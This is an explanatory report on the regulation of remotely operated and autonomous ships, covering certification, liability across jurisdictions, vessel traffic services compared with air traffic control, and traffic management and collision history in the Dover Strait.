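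One argument for seagoing officers is that the COLREGs call for "good seamanship", which officers learn by meeting other ships. Someone who has felt a loaded ship roll can also better picture what a roll angle on a screen means. Governments already recognise one another's STCW certificates, whereas a new national certificate might get little recognition abroad. A further argument applies to masters, who have to be aboard whenever anyone else is. A master qualified only for shore work could not join the ship for a harbour approach.

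Requiring sea experience might also help seafarers who lose their jobs. In May the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries. Shore posts for experienced officers are one possible answer, but there would be far fewer of these posts than jobs lost, and many would be in countries where these seafarers have no right to work.

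Supporters of a separate profession can cite the NTNU comparison of gamers and navigators, though it was too small to be conclusive. A better argument is that much of the work is new. Navigators do not learn from years on a bridge how to divide their attention among three ships or recognise that a radar picture has frozen.

If crewless ships become common, fewer junior officers will go to sea, and a centre that requires sea time will eventually run short of recruits. Under the Code, flag states may count remote work as sea service when an officer renews a certificate, but the Code has no equivalent provision for earning a first certificate.

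For the next few years, a seagoing certificate plus training in remote operations seems the safer requirement for masters and for anyone who takes direct control of a ship. Jung and colleagues proposed a similar requirement for remote navigators. The case for it is weaker for someone who only maintains the network. IMO has put off the decision. It plans to issue guidance while governments gain experience with the Code, and mandatory standards later.

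### A collision involving four countries

The *Birch*, an invented sister ship of the *Alder*, has a Greek owner and flies the Liberian flag. A Norwegian contractor runs it from the centre in Ålesund. The ship has nobody aboard when it sinks a Dutch fishing boat ten miles off the Dutch coast, injuring two of the boat's crew.

| Country | Connection | What its authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | Flag state | Certify the ship and the centre, approve the staffing, and withdraw certificates |
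| Norway | Location of the centre | Enforce Norwegian law there, such as rules on working conditions, and search the premises |
| Netherlands | Coastal state and next port | Inspect the ship in port, investigate the collision and hear claims |
| Greece | Home of the owner | Hear claims against the owner |

Liberia inspects the centre or appoints a classification society to do it. The centre needs a certificate for every ship it operates, with a full survey at the start, regular checks, and another survey after major changes to its systems. Because a contractor runs the centre, Liberia can also accept a separate safety management system for it, which must fit with the owner's.

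This becomes cumbersome when a centre serves many owners. A centre with six ships under four flags needs six certificates, and four governments have to approve its watchkeeping plan. Suppose Liberia finds that the operators are exhausted and withdraws the *Birch*'s certificate. It should then review the other certificates it has issued to that centre, but the Code does not require it to warn the other three flag states, whose ships depend on the same operators.

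Norway is best placed to inspect the centre but has no role in certifying it. A binding code could let the country where a centre is located inspect it once on behalf of every flag state. That would save work and make it harder for an owner to look for a lenient inspector. Each flag state would still have to judge whether the centre suited its own ship.

When the *Birch* reaches Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can go aboard and check its certificate, which comes with a list of approved centres. They need Norway's help to enter the room in Ålesund. Dutch investigators can ask for the electronic records of what the software and operators did, but those records need only be kept for 30 days.

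It is less clear whether the Netherlands could have kept the *Birch* out of its waters for having no crew. IMO urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of autonomous ships if satisfied that the ships comply with the Code and any extra safety measures. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, identifies this call to admit the ships as one of two points raising doubts about consistency with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. During the May debate, one state insisted on its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships.

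Prosecuting the master could also be complicated. Dutch prosecutors could argue that the harm occurred in Dutch waters, but they would need Norway to hand the master over. After a collision on the high seas, the Convention allows only the flag state or the accused's country of nationality to prosecute the master or others serving the ship. If the *Birch*'s master were a Swede working in Ålesund, Norway might be unable to prosecute a mistake made on Norwegian soil. This assumes that courts would treat a remote master like one aboard, which is untested.

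### Who pays?

The Code makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation, but existing law, which is mostly based on fault, determines who pays for damage. When two ships collide, each side normally bears the loss in proportion to its share of the blame. A shipowner is liable for the negligence of the master and crew. The Dutch fishermen would probably claim against the Greek owner and ask a court to detain the *Birch* in Rotterdam as security. The owner could then try to recover the money from the contractor.

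How well this works depends on the cause of the collision:

- If an operator ignored a clear alarm, the owner would probably pay, as it would for a careless officer on the bridge. The owner might object that the operator works for someone else. But collision law already makes shipowners answer for the mistakes of pilots they do not employ, and a court could reason in the same way.
- If the operator was supervising more ships than the approval allowed, the contractor is clearly at fault. The owner may be as well, if it knew about the practice or should have checked.
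- If the software mistook the boat for a wave and raised no alarm, perhaps nobody was careless. The fishermen would have to prove that the owner or the software company should have found the defect in testing, which would be slow and expensive.

The last case is the best argument for strict liability, under which the owner pays without anyone having to prove fault. According to IMO, one state asked for the Code's preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy. Owners choose the software, profit from it and can insure against its failures, while the fishermen can do none of these. Owners could object that they would be paying for defects they could not have found, but they could claim against the manufacturer afterwards.

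The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by defects, without proof of negligence. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. The fishermen could claim for their injuries but not for their boat, because the directive excludes property used only for work.

The international convention on limiting liability for maritime claims also lets shipowners cap what they pay. The cap for property damage depends on the ship's tonnage, and would be about \$10 million for a ship of 12,000 gross tonnage. A remote operations contractor might qualify for the same protection as an operator or manager of the ship, but a software company probably would not. Claimants would therefore have a reason to sue the software company as well after a very costly collision.

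IMO's Legal Committee handles such questions. It began reviewing its treaties for autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and agreed on a revised plan for the review before the safety committee met in May. Until it produces new rules, owners and contractors will have to divide the risk in their contracts, which do not bind the fishermen.

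### From voluntary to binding

The voluntary Code is meant as a trial for a binding version, which the IMO plans to develop in 2028, adopt by 1 July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS (IMO, 2026).

These dates have already slipped. Cain and Orford (2022), in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, reported a plan to adopt the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and bring the binding one into force on 1 January 2028. The voluntary code was adopted about a year and a half late, and the binding one is now due four years later than planned.

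The 2032 date may slip again. In May several delegations called it unrealistic and suggested 2036. The gap is four years because SOLAS amendments normally come into force only once every four years, and governments have to adopt them at least 18 months beforehand. If governments miss the July 2030 deadline by even a few months, the binding code will probably have to wait until 2036. The working group acknowledged that the date was ambitious but kept it. One view in the debate was that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

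As of early December 2026, the committee had not decided how governments should collect experience with the voluntary Code, because its working group ran out of time in May. It takes up the question at its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026).

The working group's draft instructions for December include designing a standard reporting form and a shared database. Japan and the industry group One Sea have both proposed standardised reporting. For every serious alarm on a ship supervised from shore, the form should record how many ships the operator and the master were each responsible for and how long they took to respond. Without those figures, governments will have little evidence in 2030 for deciding whether one master may command several ships.

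## How far does vessel traffic service resemble air traffic control?

Masters and remote operators are responsible for their own ships, while a vessel traffic service monitors how all the ships in its area move relative to one another. Its resemblance to air traffic control is strongest in a harbour, where a ship may need permission to leave its berth, and much weaker in open water.

### Building the traffic picture

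Traffic services combine several sensors because each has gaps. Radar detects ships whether or not they cooperate, but it cannot identify them and may miss a small wooden boat. AIS can identify ships, but only if they carry the equipment and the crew has set it up correctly. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022), the British guidance for these services, calls for software that matches the two so that each vessel appears on the display as a single track. Cameras, tide gauges and direction finders, which show where a radio call is coming from, can provide further information. Radar alone is not enough for a traffic service, though it may be enough for a "local port service", which passes on berth and weather information without following the traffic.

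Software can project each ship's track forwards, work out how close two ships will pass, and sound an alarm if the distance is too small. The alarm threshold is hard to choose. In a channel 300 metres wide, any two ships that meet will pass within 300 metres, so an alarm set at half a mile would sound every time.

An operator starts a watch with a briefing from the previous operator on the traffic, the weather, any faulty equipment, and the pilots and tugs available. *Operational Procedures for Delivering VTS* (2024), from IALA, the international body for lighthouses, buoys and other navigational aids, sets out the rest of the routine. Before arriving, a ship may have to report its route, arrival time, draught, dangerous cargo and defects. When it enters the area, the operator confirms its identity and position and tells it about the traffic ahead. The operator then only has to watch most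 ships until handing them over to the next sector or service.

Each sector normally has its own VHF radio channel, on which every ship's crew can hear both sides of each conversation. A coaster's crew that hears a tanker get permission to leave its berth knows to expect the tanker. But only one person can speak at a time, so a long exchange with a confused crew can delay a warning to another ship. The operator can move such an exchange to a different channel.

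An operator can also help a ship that is lost or whose radar has failed by reading out its position and its distance from the edge of the channel. If there is time, the operator first considers their own workload, the state of the ship's equipment and how well the two sides understand each other. The master has to accept the help and understand that it does not transfer responsibility for the ship. The aim is only to get the ship somewhere safe, where the crew can make repairs or a pilot can board.

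### Where ships have to take part

Some people in shipping feared that vessel traffic services would take over part of the master's job, and the guidelines IMO issued in 1985 left decisions about navigating and manoeuvring with the master. IMO added the first regulation on traffic services to SOLAS in 1997, almost 50 years after Liverpool got its harbour radar. The current version, regulation V/12, has been in force since July 2002.

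Under V/12, governments undertake to arrange a traffic service where they think the volume of traffic or the degree of risk justifies one. They can make it compulsory only within their territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Further out, they can attach the service to a routeing or mandatory reporting system that IMO has adopted, or offer a service that ships join voluntarily. Ships have to obey the rules of the IMO system, but IALA's *Provision of a VTS* (2021) cautions that the legal basis for any further powers may need examining.

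Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may not hamper ships passing through an international strait, even within 12 miles of its coast. V/12 does not affect ships' rights there, so the state cannot use a traffic service to keep out a ship it distrusts. If it wants foreign ships to follow particular lanes, it has to propose them to IMO.

Resolution A.1158(32), which IMO adopted in December 2021 to replace its 1997 guidelines, gives the details. It is not binding in itself, but V/12 requires governments to follow IMO's guidelines wherever possible. Participating ships should send the reports the service requires and take account of its information, advice and warnings. They should also comply with its instructions unless they have safety or environmental reasons not to. The master remains ultimately responsible for the ship.

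Each flag state also has to try to make its ships comply. If the *Alder* ignored a traffic service abroad, the service could report it to Norway, which should take appropriate action. Such action may deter an owner from ignoring the next instruction, but it comes too late to prevent a collision.

### What an operator may say

An operator can begin a message with a single word that shows how much force it has. IMO's *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) Standard Phrases* defines eight of these words, and four of them matter most here:

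- **Information** is an observed fact, for example that a tanker has stopped because of fog. The ship decides what to do about it.
- **A warning** tells the ship about a danger, such as an obstruction in the channel. The ship should pay attention immediately, but the response is up to those in charge of it.
- **Advice** is a recommendation. The ship should consider it very carefully but may decline it.
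- **An instruction** is legally binding, and the operator needs the authority to give it. The ship has to comply unless there is a safety reason not to, which it must report to the operator.

Even an instruction should tell the ship what to achieve and leave the controls to the people on the bridge. IALA's 2021 guideline, revised in June 2026, rules out orders such as "Stop Engine" or "Hard to Starboard". An operator who gave such an order might not know that the engine was slow to reverse, or that a yacht too small for the shore radar to detect was close on the ship's right.

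The limits of an instruction are less settled. IMO gives "alter course" as an example of an instruction. IALA classes changes of course and speed as advice, and its only example of an instruction in a developing emergency is to keep clear of an area. It adds that a service should think carefully before authorising its operators to give instructions in such situations. Operators watching the same encounter in different countries might therefore have quite different powers.

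An example makes the distinctions easier to see. Suppose the tanker *Cedar* and the coaster *Rowan*, two invented ships with crews aboard, are near a port on a clear day, inside the territorial sea. The *Cedar* is heading north at 12 knots along the fairway, the main route into the port. The *Rowan* is heading east at the same speed and is about to cross the fairway. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in 18 minutes. The *Rowan* has the *Cedar* on its right, so under the COLREGs the *Rowan* must give way and the *Cedar* must hold its course and speed.

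| Time left | Distance apart | What the operator may say | What the masters decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 5.1 miles | Information to the *Rowan*: a tanker is coming up the fairway at 12 knots | *Rowan*: whether there is a risk of collision, and when to act |
| 12 minutes | 3.4 miles | A warning to both ships about the risk of collision, and a question to the *Rowan* about its intentions | *Rowan*: whether to turn right, slow down or stop |
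| 8 minutes | 2.3 miles | Advice to the *Rowan*: pass behind the *Cedar* | *Rowan*: whether to take the advice |
| 5 minutes | 1.4 miles | An instruction to the *Rowan*: do not cross the fairway | *Rowan*: how to comply, or whether doing so would be unsafe. *Cedar*: whether to stop waiting and manoeuvre |
| 2 minutes | 0.6 miles | A warning to other ships to keep clear, while a colleague alerts the rescue services | Both: which manoeuvre gives the best chance of avoiding the collision |

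The times are illustrative, and an operator who saw the danger late could go straight to an instruction. The instruction in the table resembles an example in *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) Standard Phrases*, from JICA, Japan's international aid agency. That instruction leaves the *Rowan*'s master free to turn, slow down or stop. If the same encounter happened 20 miles offshore, in a service that ships join voluntarily, the operator could normally go no further than advice.

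Advice to the wrong ship could cause the collision. If the operator told the *Cedar* to turn left just as the *Rowan* turned right to pass behind it, the two would be heading for each other again. The COLREGs discourage that left turn for this reason, and IMO does not allow operators to modify the COLREGs with a "request".

The operator's power also depends entirely on someone answering the radio. If nobody on the *Rowan* replies, the operator can alert the *Cedar* and perhaps send a patrol boat, but cannot turn either ship. The staff of a remote operations centre could turn their own ship but would have no authority over the other.

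### How a controller keeps aircraft apart

Air traffic control starts before take-off. The airline files a flight plan that includes the route, height and speed, and the controller answers with a clearance. EU (2016) rules define a clearance as authorisation to proceed under conditions that the control unit specifies. The British rules in UK CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* require one before a controlled flight begins. A pilot who finds the clearance unsatisfactory has to tell the controller, who will change it if practicable.

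During the flight, controllers compare each aircraft's planned movements with its actual position and issue further clearances to prevent collisions. They also coordinate with the next control unit before handing an aircraft over. The UK CAA's *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service* requires controllers to separate aircraft vertically or horizontally. The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, or 2,000 feet above about 41,000 feet. Horizontal minimums depend partly on how well the controller can see the aircraft. The FAA's *Radar Separation*, part of the rules for American controllers, usually requires three nautical miles close to the radar and five miles further away. Small aircraft may have to stay up to eight miles behind the largest airliners because of the turbulence those airliners leave.

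Two airliners could be on a collision course at the same height, crossing at right angles like the *Cedar* and the *Rowan*, but at 450 knots each. Five minutes before the collision, they would be 53 miles apart. The controller could tell one of them to descend by 1,000 feet, which takes about 40 seconds at an ordinary rate of descent. They would then cross safely without either pilot having to work out who should give way. If the controller did nothing, the airliners would break the five-mile minimum 28 seconds before colliding.

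A fixed minimum also makes mistakes easy to identify. Two airliners that pass four miles apart at the same height may have been in no danger, but the controller has still lost the required separation, and someone can investigate why. A vessel traffic service has no such general figure, so people can disagree about whether two ships had a near miss. In autumn 2026, IALA's committee on traffic services approved a paper on detecting near misses automatically, according to IALA's *Documents to be approved*.

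Air traffic controllers separate only some aircraft from one another. Airservices Australia's *Separation standards* explains that airliners fly under instrument flight rules, while most light aircraft fly under visual rules. In the Class D airspace around many British airports, a controller has to keep airliners apart from one another but not from light aircraft flying under visual rules, whose pilots get information about other traffic and avoid it by eye, much as ships' crews do. The UK CAA also allows a pilot to take over separation from another aircraft in some airspace, by day and in good weather, if the other pilot agrees.

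Controllers' instructions also have limits. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend rather than their collision-warning system's instruction to climb. Pilots now follow the warning system when the two conflict.

### The two services compared

| | Vessel traffic service | Air traffic control | Main reason for the difference |
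|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps vehicles apart | The masters, under the COLREGs | The controller, for flights entitled to separation | Law and custom |
| Required separation | No general figure, though a port may set one | Usually 3 or 5 miles, or 1,000 feet vertically | Mostly physics |
| Prior clearance | Sometimes, to leave a berth or enter a channel | For every controlled flight | Law |
| Shared radio channel | Yes, within a sector | Yes, within a sector | Little difference |
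| Small craft outside the system | Many, often in the same water as large ships | Many, but usually in other airspace unless cleared to enter | Law and custom |
| Time to react when crossing from 5 miles | About 18 minutes | 28 seconds | Physics |
| Ability to stop | Yes, but a large ship needs a long distance | Not in flight, though an aircraft can circle | Physics |
| Training | In the UK, an operator's certificate and on-the-job training | A licence with ratings, approval for the particular unit and a medical certificate | Law and custom |
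| Legal duty | To inform ships and respond to unsafe situations | To prevent collisions between aircraft under control | Law |

Norris (2018), in *Comparing the bigger picture*, argues that vessel traffic service and air traffic control are similar in concept because both exist to keep traffic in an area safe and moving. The main differences, according to Norris, are that ships are guided for only a small part of their voyage and in much less detail. Some airline pilots say cynically that navigation is no longer part of their job, a complaint few ships' officers could make about a vessel traffic service.

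### Physics, law and custom

Norris attributes part of the difference to what each person can see. An airline pilot has a poor view of traffic above, below and behind, while a controller's radar covers all of it. At sea, the traffic service has a better view of the whole waterway, but the officers on the bridge have a better view of what is close to them, including small boats that the service may not detect. This is a good reason for leaving the manoeuvre to the ship. The reason is weaker when nobody is aboard, because the remote operator can't look out from the bridge either, but the operator still has the ship's own cameras and radar, which are usually much closer to the danger than the traffic service's sensors.

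Ships move slowly enough that an operator has time to inform, warn and advise before resorting to an instruction, which is why the present arrangement can work. But ships also respond slowly, so aviation's separation minimums cannot simply be scaled down. An airliner at 450 knots covers five nautical miles in 40 seconds. A ship at 12 knots covers about 250 metres in that time, which is less than the length of the largest container ships and far less than most big ships need to stop. A minimum of several miles would be just as useless in a river. A port can still set a distance that suits its own channel, and IALA lists extra separation between ships among the measures for fog and other bad conditions.

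Physics does not determine who makes the decisions, however. Airliners and light aircraft obey the same physics, but controllers separate the airliners and leave many light aircraft pilots to avoid other traffic themselves. A tanker handles much the same on either side of a port boundary, but may have to wait for permission to move when it is inside. According to IALA, permission means only that the traffic service considers the move safe, and the master can still decide against it. A refusal is firmer, since the service may issue it as an instruction.

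International law accounts for much of this. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each country has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and a scheduled airliner needs permission to enter. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea and don't need to ask. The difference is greater on the high seas, where countries have agreed through the International Civil Aviation Organization to divide up the control of flights. Controllers in Canada or Britain separate the airliners that pass over the *Alder* in mid-Atlantic, but no public service keeps the *Alder* away from other ships.

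Custom reinforces the law, since masters navigated without help from shore for centuries before radar, whereas airlines and air traffic control developed together. *The High Seas* (2017), by NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, notes that outside a few very busy areas ships still depend largely on the captain's training and on keeping clear of each other.

Whether vessel traffic service covers small craft is partly a government's choice. Canada's new rules for traffic service zones, in force since 31 March 2026, cover vessels of 300 gross tonnage or more and some others, such as those towing another vessel, according to Transport Canada's *Coming into force of the Vessel Traffic Services Zones Regulations (SOR/2025-275)* (2026). A government could lower the threshold, but a yacht or a kayak would then need suitable equipment and someone free to answer the radio, and the operator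 would have many more tracks to watch. A light aircraft can often avoid controlled airspace by flying around or below it, but a fishing boat leaving harbour may have to cross the main channel.

Training and legal duty are the easiest differences to change, at least in principle. British operators need a certificate and on-the-job training, and supervisors need a further certificate. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency warns ports that if an operator fails to act competently and ships collide, national law determines liability case by case. An operator who had to keep ships apart, as a controller does aircraft, would face a much greater risk of being held liable. Ports would probably want more staff and better sensors before accepting that duty.

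### Remote pilots and remote operators

A remote operator's counterpart in aviation is the drone pilot, not the controller. When a large drone flies in controlled airspace, its pilot asks a controller for clearance, as other pilots do. The *Alder*'s operator deals with a traffic service in much the same way, but receives less direction from it than a pilot does from a controller.

An air traffic controller can work from screens without being a remote pilot. Since 2021, controllers for London City Airport have worked in Hampshire, watching the runway on a wall of screens fed by cameras. They give pilots instructions but cannot fly the aircraft themselves.

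Drone rules may therefore be a better model for shore centres than control tower rules. The EU places drones in "open", "specific" or "certified" categories based on where they will fly, the risk involved and how automated they are (Orzechowski, 2025, *Autonomous inland shipping*). An autonomous drone flying out of its pilot's sight comes under "specific", and one carrying people or dangerous goods comes under "certified". The MASS Code is broadly similar in that it ties a ship's approval to particular conditions. American rules were stricter in 2025, generally requiring drones to stay within sight unless the operator had a waiver.

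Aviation also plans for lost links. The pilot of a large drone normally arranges in advance what the drone will do if its link fails, such as flying to a set point and circling there, so that controllers can move other aircraft out of its way. A vessel traffic service would find the same information about the *Alder* useful, but it lacks a controller's powers and could only warn other ships to keep clear.

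The comparison with drones has limits, because a small drone that loses its link can often land within minutes, while a bulk carrier stays in traffic for hours. Aviation authorities can also reserve airspace for drones until they trust the drones to mix with other aircraft, whereas the *Alder* has to share its lane with every other ship going the same way.

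## How is traffic managed in the Dover Strait?

The Dover Strait is about 18 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and most ships sailing between the Atlantic and the North Sea ports pass through it. According to the British government's *Dover Strait crossings*, more than 400 commercial ships use it every day, and ferries make more than 100 trips a day across the main flow of traffic. The 400 may include the ferries, but even that leaves about 150 other ships a day going each way, which at 12 knots would be about two miles apart on average. The *Alder* would usually have about six ships going the same way within six miles of it, not counting oncoming ships, ferries and fishing boats.

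The strait is hard to navigate as well as crowded. Tides are strong, visibility is often poor, and a large ship may need several miles to stop or turn. The Varne sandbank lies in the middle of the south-westbound lane. The ferries can hardly make way for every other ship, given how much freight they carry. *Calais freight down but boost for rail* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the Port of Boulogne-Calais alone handled 1.7 million cross-Channel lorries in 2025, or about 4,700 a day.

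### The lanes and Rule 10

Ships keep to the right, as cars do in France. Those heading south-west use a lane on the English side, and those heading north-east use one on the French side, with a separation zone between them. Inshore traffic zones for local vessels run along parts of both coasts. Rule 10 of the COLREGs sets out how ships must use such a scheme, and *MGN 364 (M+F) Amendment 2 Navigation Safety* (2024) explains how the British authorities interpret it:

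- A ship using a lane follows its direction and normally joins or leaves at the ends.
- A ship crossing a lane does so on a heading as close to a right angle as practicable, and without stopping. Only the heading counts, so a ferry complies even if the tide carries it sideways.
- Through traffic stays out of the inshore zones. Fog or a crowded lane is not a good enough excuse, but a ship may enter to avoid immediate danger or to reach a port or pilot station there.
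- Fishing vessels, sailing vessels and anything under 20 metres long must not impede a ship following a lane. In the British view, that means not forcing it to change course or speed.

A ship in a lane has no priority over a ferry crossing it. The ordinary crossing rule applies, so the ship that has the other on its right gives way. A ferry leaving Calais enters the north-east lane from the right of the ships in it, so they give way to the ferry. It then enters the south-west lane from the left of the ships there and must give way to them. A ferry leaving Dover crosses the south-west lane first, where ships give way to it, and then gives way to ships in the north-east lane.

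*The Dover Strait Traffic Separation Scheme and the Collision Regulations* (Irving, 1983) reports the problems a committee of local mariners found with ferries crossing the traffic lanes. Ferries often ran along the coast and then turned sharply to cross at a right angle, so a ship in the lane could not tell when it would suddenly have to give way. If the ferry had to give way instead, turning right could point it against the flow of the lane. Lanes less than four miles wide left little room to resolve these situations.

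### Two shore stations

Britain and France jointly monitor the strait from coastguard centres at Dover and Cap Gris-Nez, respectively. The British service, long called the Channel Navigation Information Service, has been called Channel VTS since 2024. Every ship of 300 gross tonnage or more must report to one of the two centres under a scheme called CALDOVREP.

| | Heading south-west | Heading north-east |
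|---|---|---|
| Lane | English side | French side |
| Station | Dover Coastguard | Gris-Nez Traffic |
| VHF channel | 11 | 13 |
| When to report | Before a line from North Foreland to the French–Belgian border | Two miles before a line from the Royal Sovereign light tower to the French coast |

The report gives the ship's identity, position, course, speed, draught, route, dangerous cargo and any defects. Ferries on regular short crossings need only say that they have left port, because their companies keep the cargo lists ashore. The stations broadcast warnings about the weather, faulty buoys, ships under tow and other hazards. Dover does so every hour, or every half hour when visibility is below two miles.

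At Dover, two officers on a shift often track more than 1,000 vessels over a larger area that includes the approaches to the Thames, according to HM Coastguard's *Inside the Control Room*. Remote operators struggle with six ships. The Dover officers can track so many because someone else is in charge of each ship, and they only have to notice the few causing trouble. Keith Bennett, a team leader there, compares the work to air traffic control in slow motion and two dimensions. The resemblance is closest near the Thames, where Bennett's team "stack up" large ships waiting to enter.

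### A ship in the wrong lane

Suppose a coaster enters the north-east lane heading south-west, making it what officers call a "rogue". Officers at the station see this on radar, identify the ship by AIS and contact it. The master should then check the ship's course and position and correct the mistake immediately. Meanwhile, the officers warn other traffic that a ship in that part of the strait appears to be breaking the rules.

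The station also keeps the evidence. If the ship is bound for a British port, the authorities there may act against it and, in a serious case, prosecute the master or owner. Otherwise they send the evidence to the flag state. In the *Alder*'s case, Norway could then reconsider its approval of the shore centre.

These measures do not turn the coaster around, and the stations cannot exempt it from the rules. A master who wants to use the English inshore zone must decide whether Rule 10 permits it and report the decision, because neither Channel VTS nor the coastguard can give permission. *Dover Strait crossings* describes the service's purpose as giving mariners information for "on-board navigational decisions", which implies that someone is aboard.

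A warning from shore also has to reach someone who acts on it. On 23 April 2001, the French fishing vessel *Saint Jacques II* was crossing the south-west lane in breach of the right-angle rule. The British station broadcast a warning about it to all ships, but it still collided with the tanker *Gudermes*. According to MAIB, Britain's marine accident investigator, the two vessels had been on a steady bearing for about 16 minutes, a classic sign that ships will collide.

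### From voluntary lanes to compulsory ones

*Ships' Routeing* (Paton, 1983) traces the idea of traffic lanes to an anonymous article of 1857 that proposed one-way routes through the English Channel. The navigation institutes of Britain, France and Germany took up the idea in the early 1960s. The lanes opened in September 1967, and ships were advised but not required to use them.

On 11 January 1971 the freighter *Paracas*, which had taken a shortcut instead of the recommended route, hit the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* in fog. The tanker exploded and eight people died. The next day the *Brandenburg* struck the wreck, and 21 of its crew died. In late February the *Niki* also struck the wreckage, despite a lightship and extra buoys, and all 21 people aboard died. According to HM Coastguard's *The three channel disasters that gave rise to modern Vessel Traffic Services*, these losses led to compulsory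 lanes.

The traffic lanes in the Dover Strait were voluntary at first. The Institute of Navigation's *Traffic Separation in the Dover Strait* (1971) records that, shortly before the *Niki* sank, an expert committee discussed making them mandatory and concluded that enforcement would probably be impossible. The committee suggested considering radar surveillance. Britain opened its information service in 1972, and some countries began requiring their own ships to follow the lanes. Rule 10 made the lanes compulsory for all ships on 15 July 1977, and reporting became mandatory in 1999.

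### Did the lanes prevent collisions?

Collisions in the Dover Strait fell a great deal after the traffic lanes opened, but by less than a 2003 article suggested. It compared 60 collisions in 1956–60 with 16 in the twenty years after the opening. Cockcroft, whose research had supplied the second figure, pointed out in *The Dover Strait Traffic Separation Scheme* (2004) that it covered only five years.

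| Years | Conditions | Collisions | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–60 | No lanes | 60 | 12 |
| 1976–80 | Lanes and radar monitoring, compulsory for all from July 1977 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 1999–2001 | Compulsory lanes, monitoring and reporting | 13 | 4.3 |

The corrected figures still show a fall of about 73% between the first two periods. The later rise, from 3.2 to 4.3 collisions a year, could easily be chance because the numbers are so small. Studies also count collisions differently. Cockcroft (1983), in *The Effectiveness of Ship Routing off North West Europe*, included trading ships over 100 tons and warned that the figures were not a precise record. Dare and Lewison (1980), in *The Recent Casualty Record in the Dover Strait*, counted collisions involving at least one ship of 500 tons or more. They found six in the first half of 1979, the first time since 1969 that the rate had reached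 one a month, even though the lanes were compulsory by then and there were fewer rogues.

The cause of the long-term fall is less clear. Collisions did not clearly drop soon after 1967, as they should have if the lanes alone were responsible. The 1971 committee found roughly the same rate in the 44 months before and after the lanes opened. Collisions per foggy day had fallen by about 20%, but Black (1971), in *Collisions in the Dover Strait*, noted that they might have been falling already, as more ships carried radar and simulator training improved. Once Black allowed for that trend, the lanes' opening coincided with an increase far too small to be significant.

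That is weak evidence against lanes, because many ships were ignoring them. About 70% of the collisions happened in the one-way lanes, and 60% of those appeared to be between ships travelling in opposite directions, so one was probably going the wrong way. Black tested only the effect of recommending lanes, over less than four years.

Lanes should mainly prevent head-on collisions, whereas radar and training should help prevent every kind, so the number of head-on collisions is better evidence of the lanes' effect than the total. Paton, using Cockcroft's data, reports that collisions between ships on opposite courses in the English Channel fell from about three and a half a year in 1957–68 to two a year in 1969–77. If those averages represent about 42 and 18 collisions, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20. The remaining collisions tended to happen in the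 gaps between separation schemes. Better radar cannot easily explain this, since ships carried the same radar in the gaps as in the lanes.

The lanes probably account for a good part of the decline in collisions, though nobody can reliably say what percentage. Fewer ferry crossings cannot explain the early decline, since Cockcroft's letter gives a figure of about 140 a day for 1972 and a 1977 survey implies about 150.

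Shore surveillance probably helped by reducing the number of rogues, but masters and pilots told Irving's committee that crossing vessels now waited longer before giving way. Irving blamed fear of prosecution, because a ferry that turned away from a ship might look on the shore radar as if it were breaking the right-angle rule. An autonomous ship could also give way late if its software were programmed with a heavy penalty for leaving the right-angle heading.

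More recent figures count near misses as well as accidents. French evidence to the Cranston Inquiry, a British investigation into the deaths of migrants in the Channel, lists 720 close-quarters situations, 241 damaged vessels and no shipwrecks in the Channel and North Sea region in 2016. The region is much larger than the strait, so these numbers can't be added to the table. But near misses are common enough that a change in risk would show up in them years before it showed up in collisions, provided the stations keep defining them the same way.

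### Crossings with nobody aboard

In May 2019 the 12-metre *Maxlimer* carried a box of cargo from Tollesbury, in Essex, to Ostend and back without a crew. An autopilot held the course, and people ashore made every decision using radar, AIS, charts and cameras. *The Ocean-Going Autonomous Ship* (Felski and Zwolak, 2020) states clearly that the voyage was therefore not autonomous. The main satellite link had several backups, including a second satellite network and mobile phone masts.

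The crossing took 22 hours out and 21 back, and the boat exchanged AIS signals with 588 ships and stations. *The Assessment of Unmanned Vessel Operation in Heavy Traffic Areas* (Zwolak, Miętkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) plots five of its encounters, in which all the vessels followed the COLREGs. A dredger and two container ships gave way to the boat, a 399-metre container ship overtook it safely, and it gave way to a 288-metre bulk carrier.

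The encounters happened in real traffic that nobody had arranged, so they are stronger evidence than a simulator run. But in four of the five, the other ship had to act, so only one shows the shore operator giving way. The researchers, one of whom worked for the boat's maker, chose the examples. Both ports also lie outside the CALDOVREP area, and Felski and Zwolak describe the route as crossing the entrance to the Channel, so it was a better test of the strait's approaches than of its narrowest part.

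Later uncrewed trips provide less evidence about navigating in traffic than their headlines suggest. Marine Technology News' *First Underwater Drone Crossing of the English Channel* (2023) reports that a 10-kilogram drone crossed from Folkestone to Wissant in under eight hours that year, but an underwater craft mostly avoids surface traffic. Marine Technology News' *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* reports that in a 2026 demonstration the uncrewed *Pioneer* spent more than 100 hours under remote control while surveying in the English Channel, which is different from following a lane through ferry traffic.

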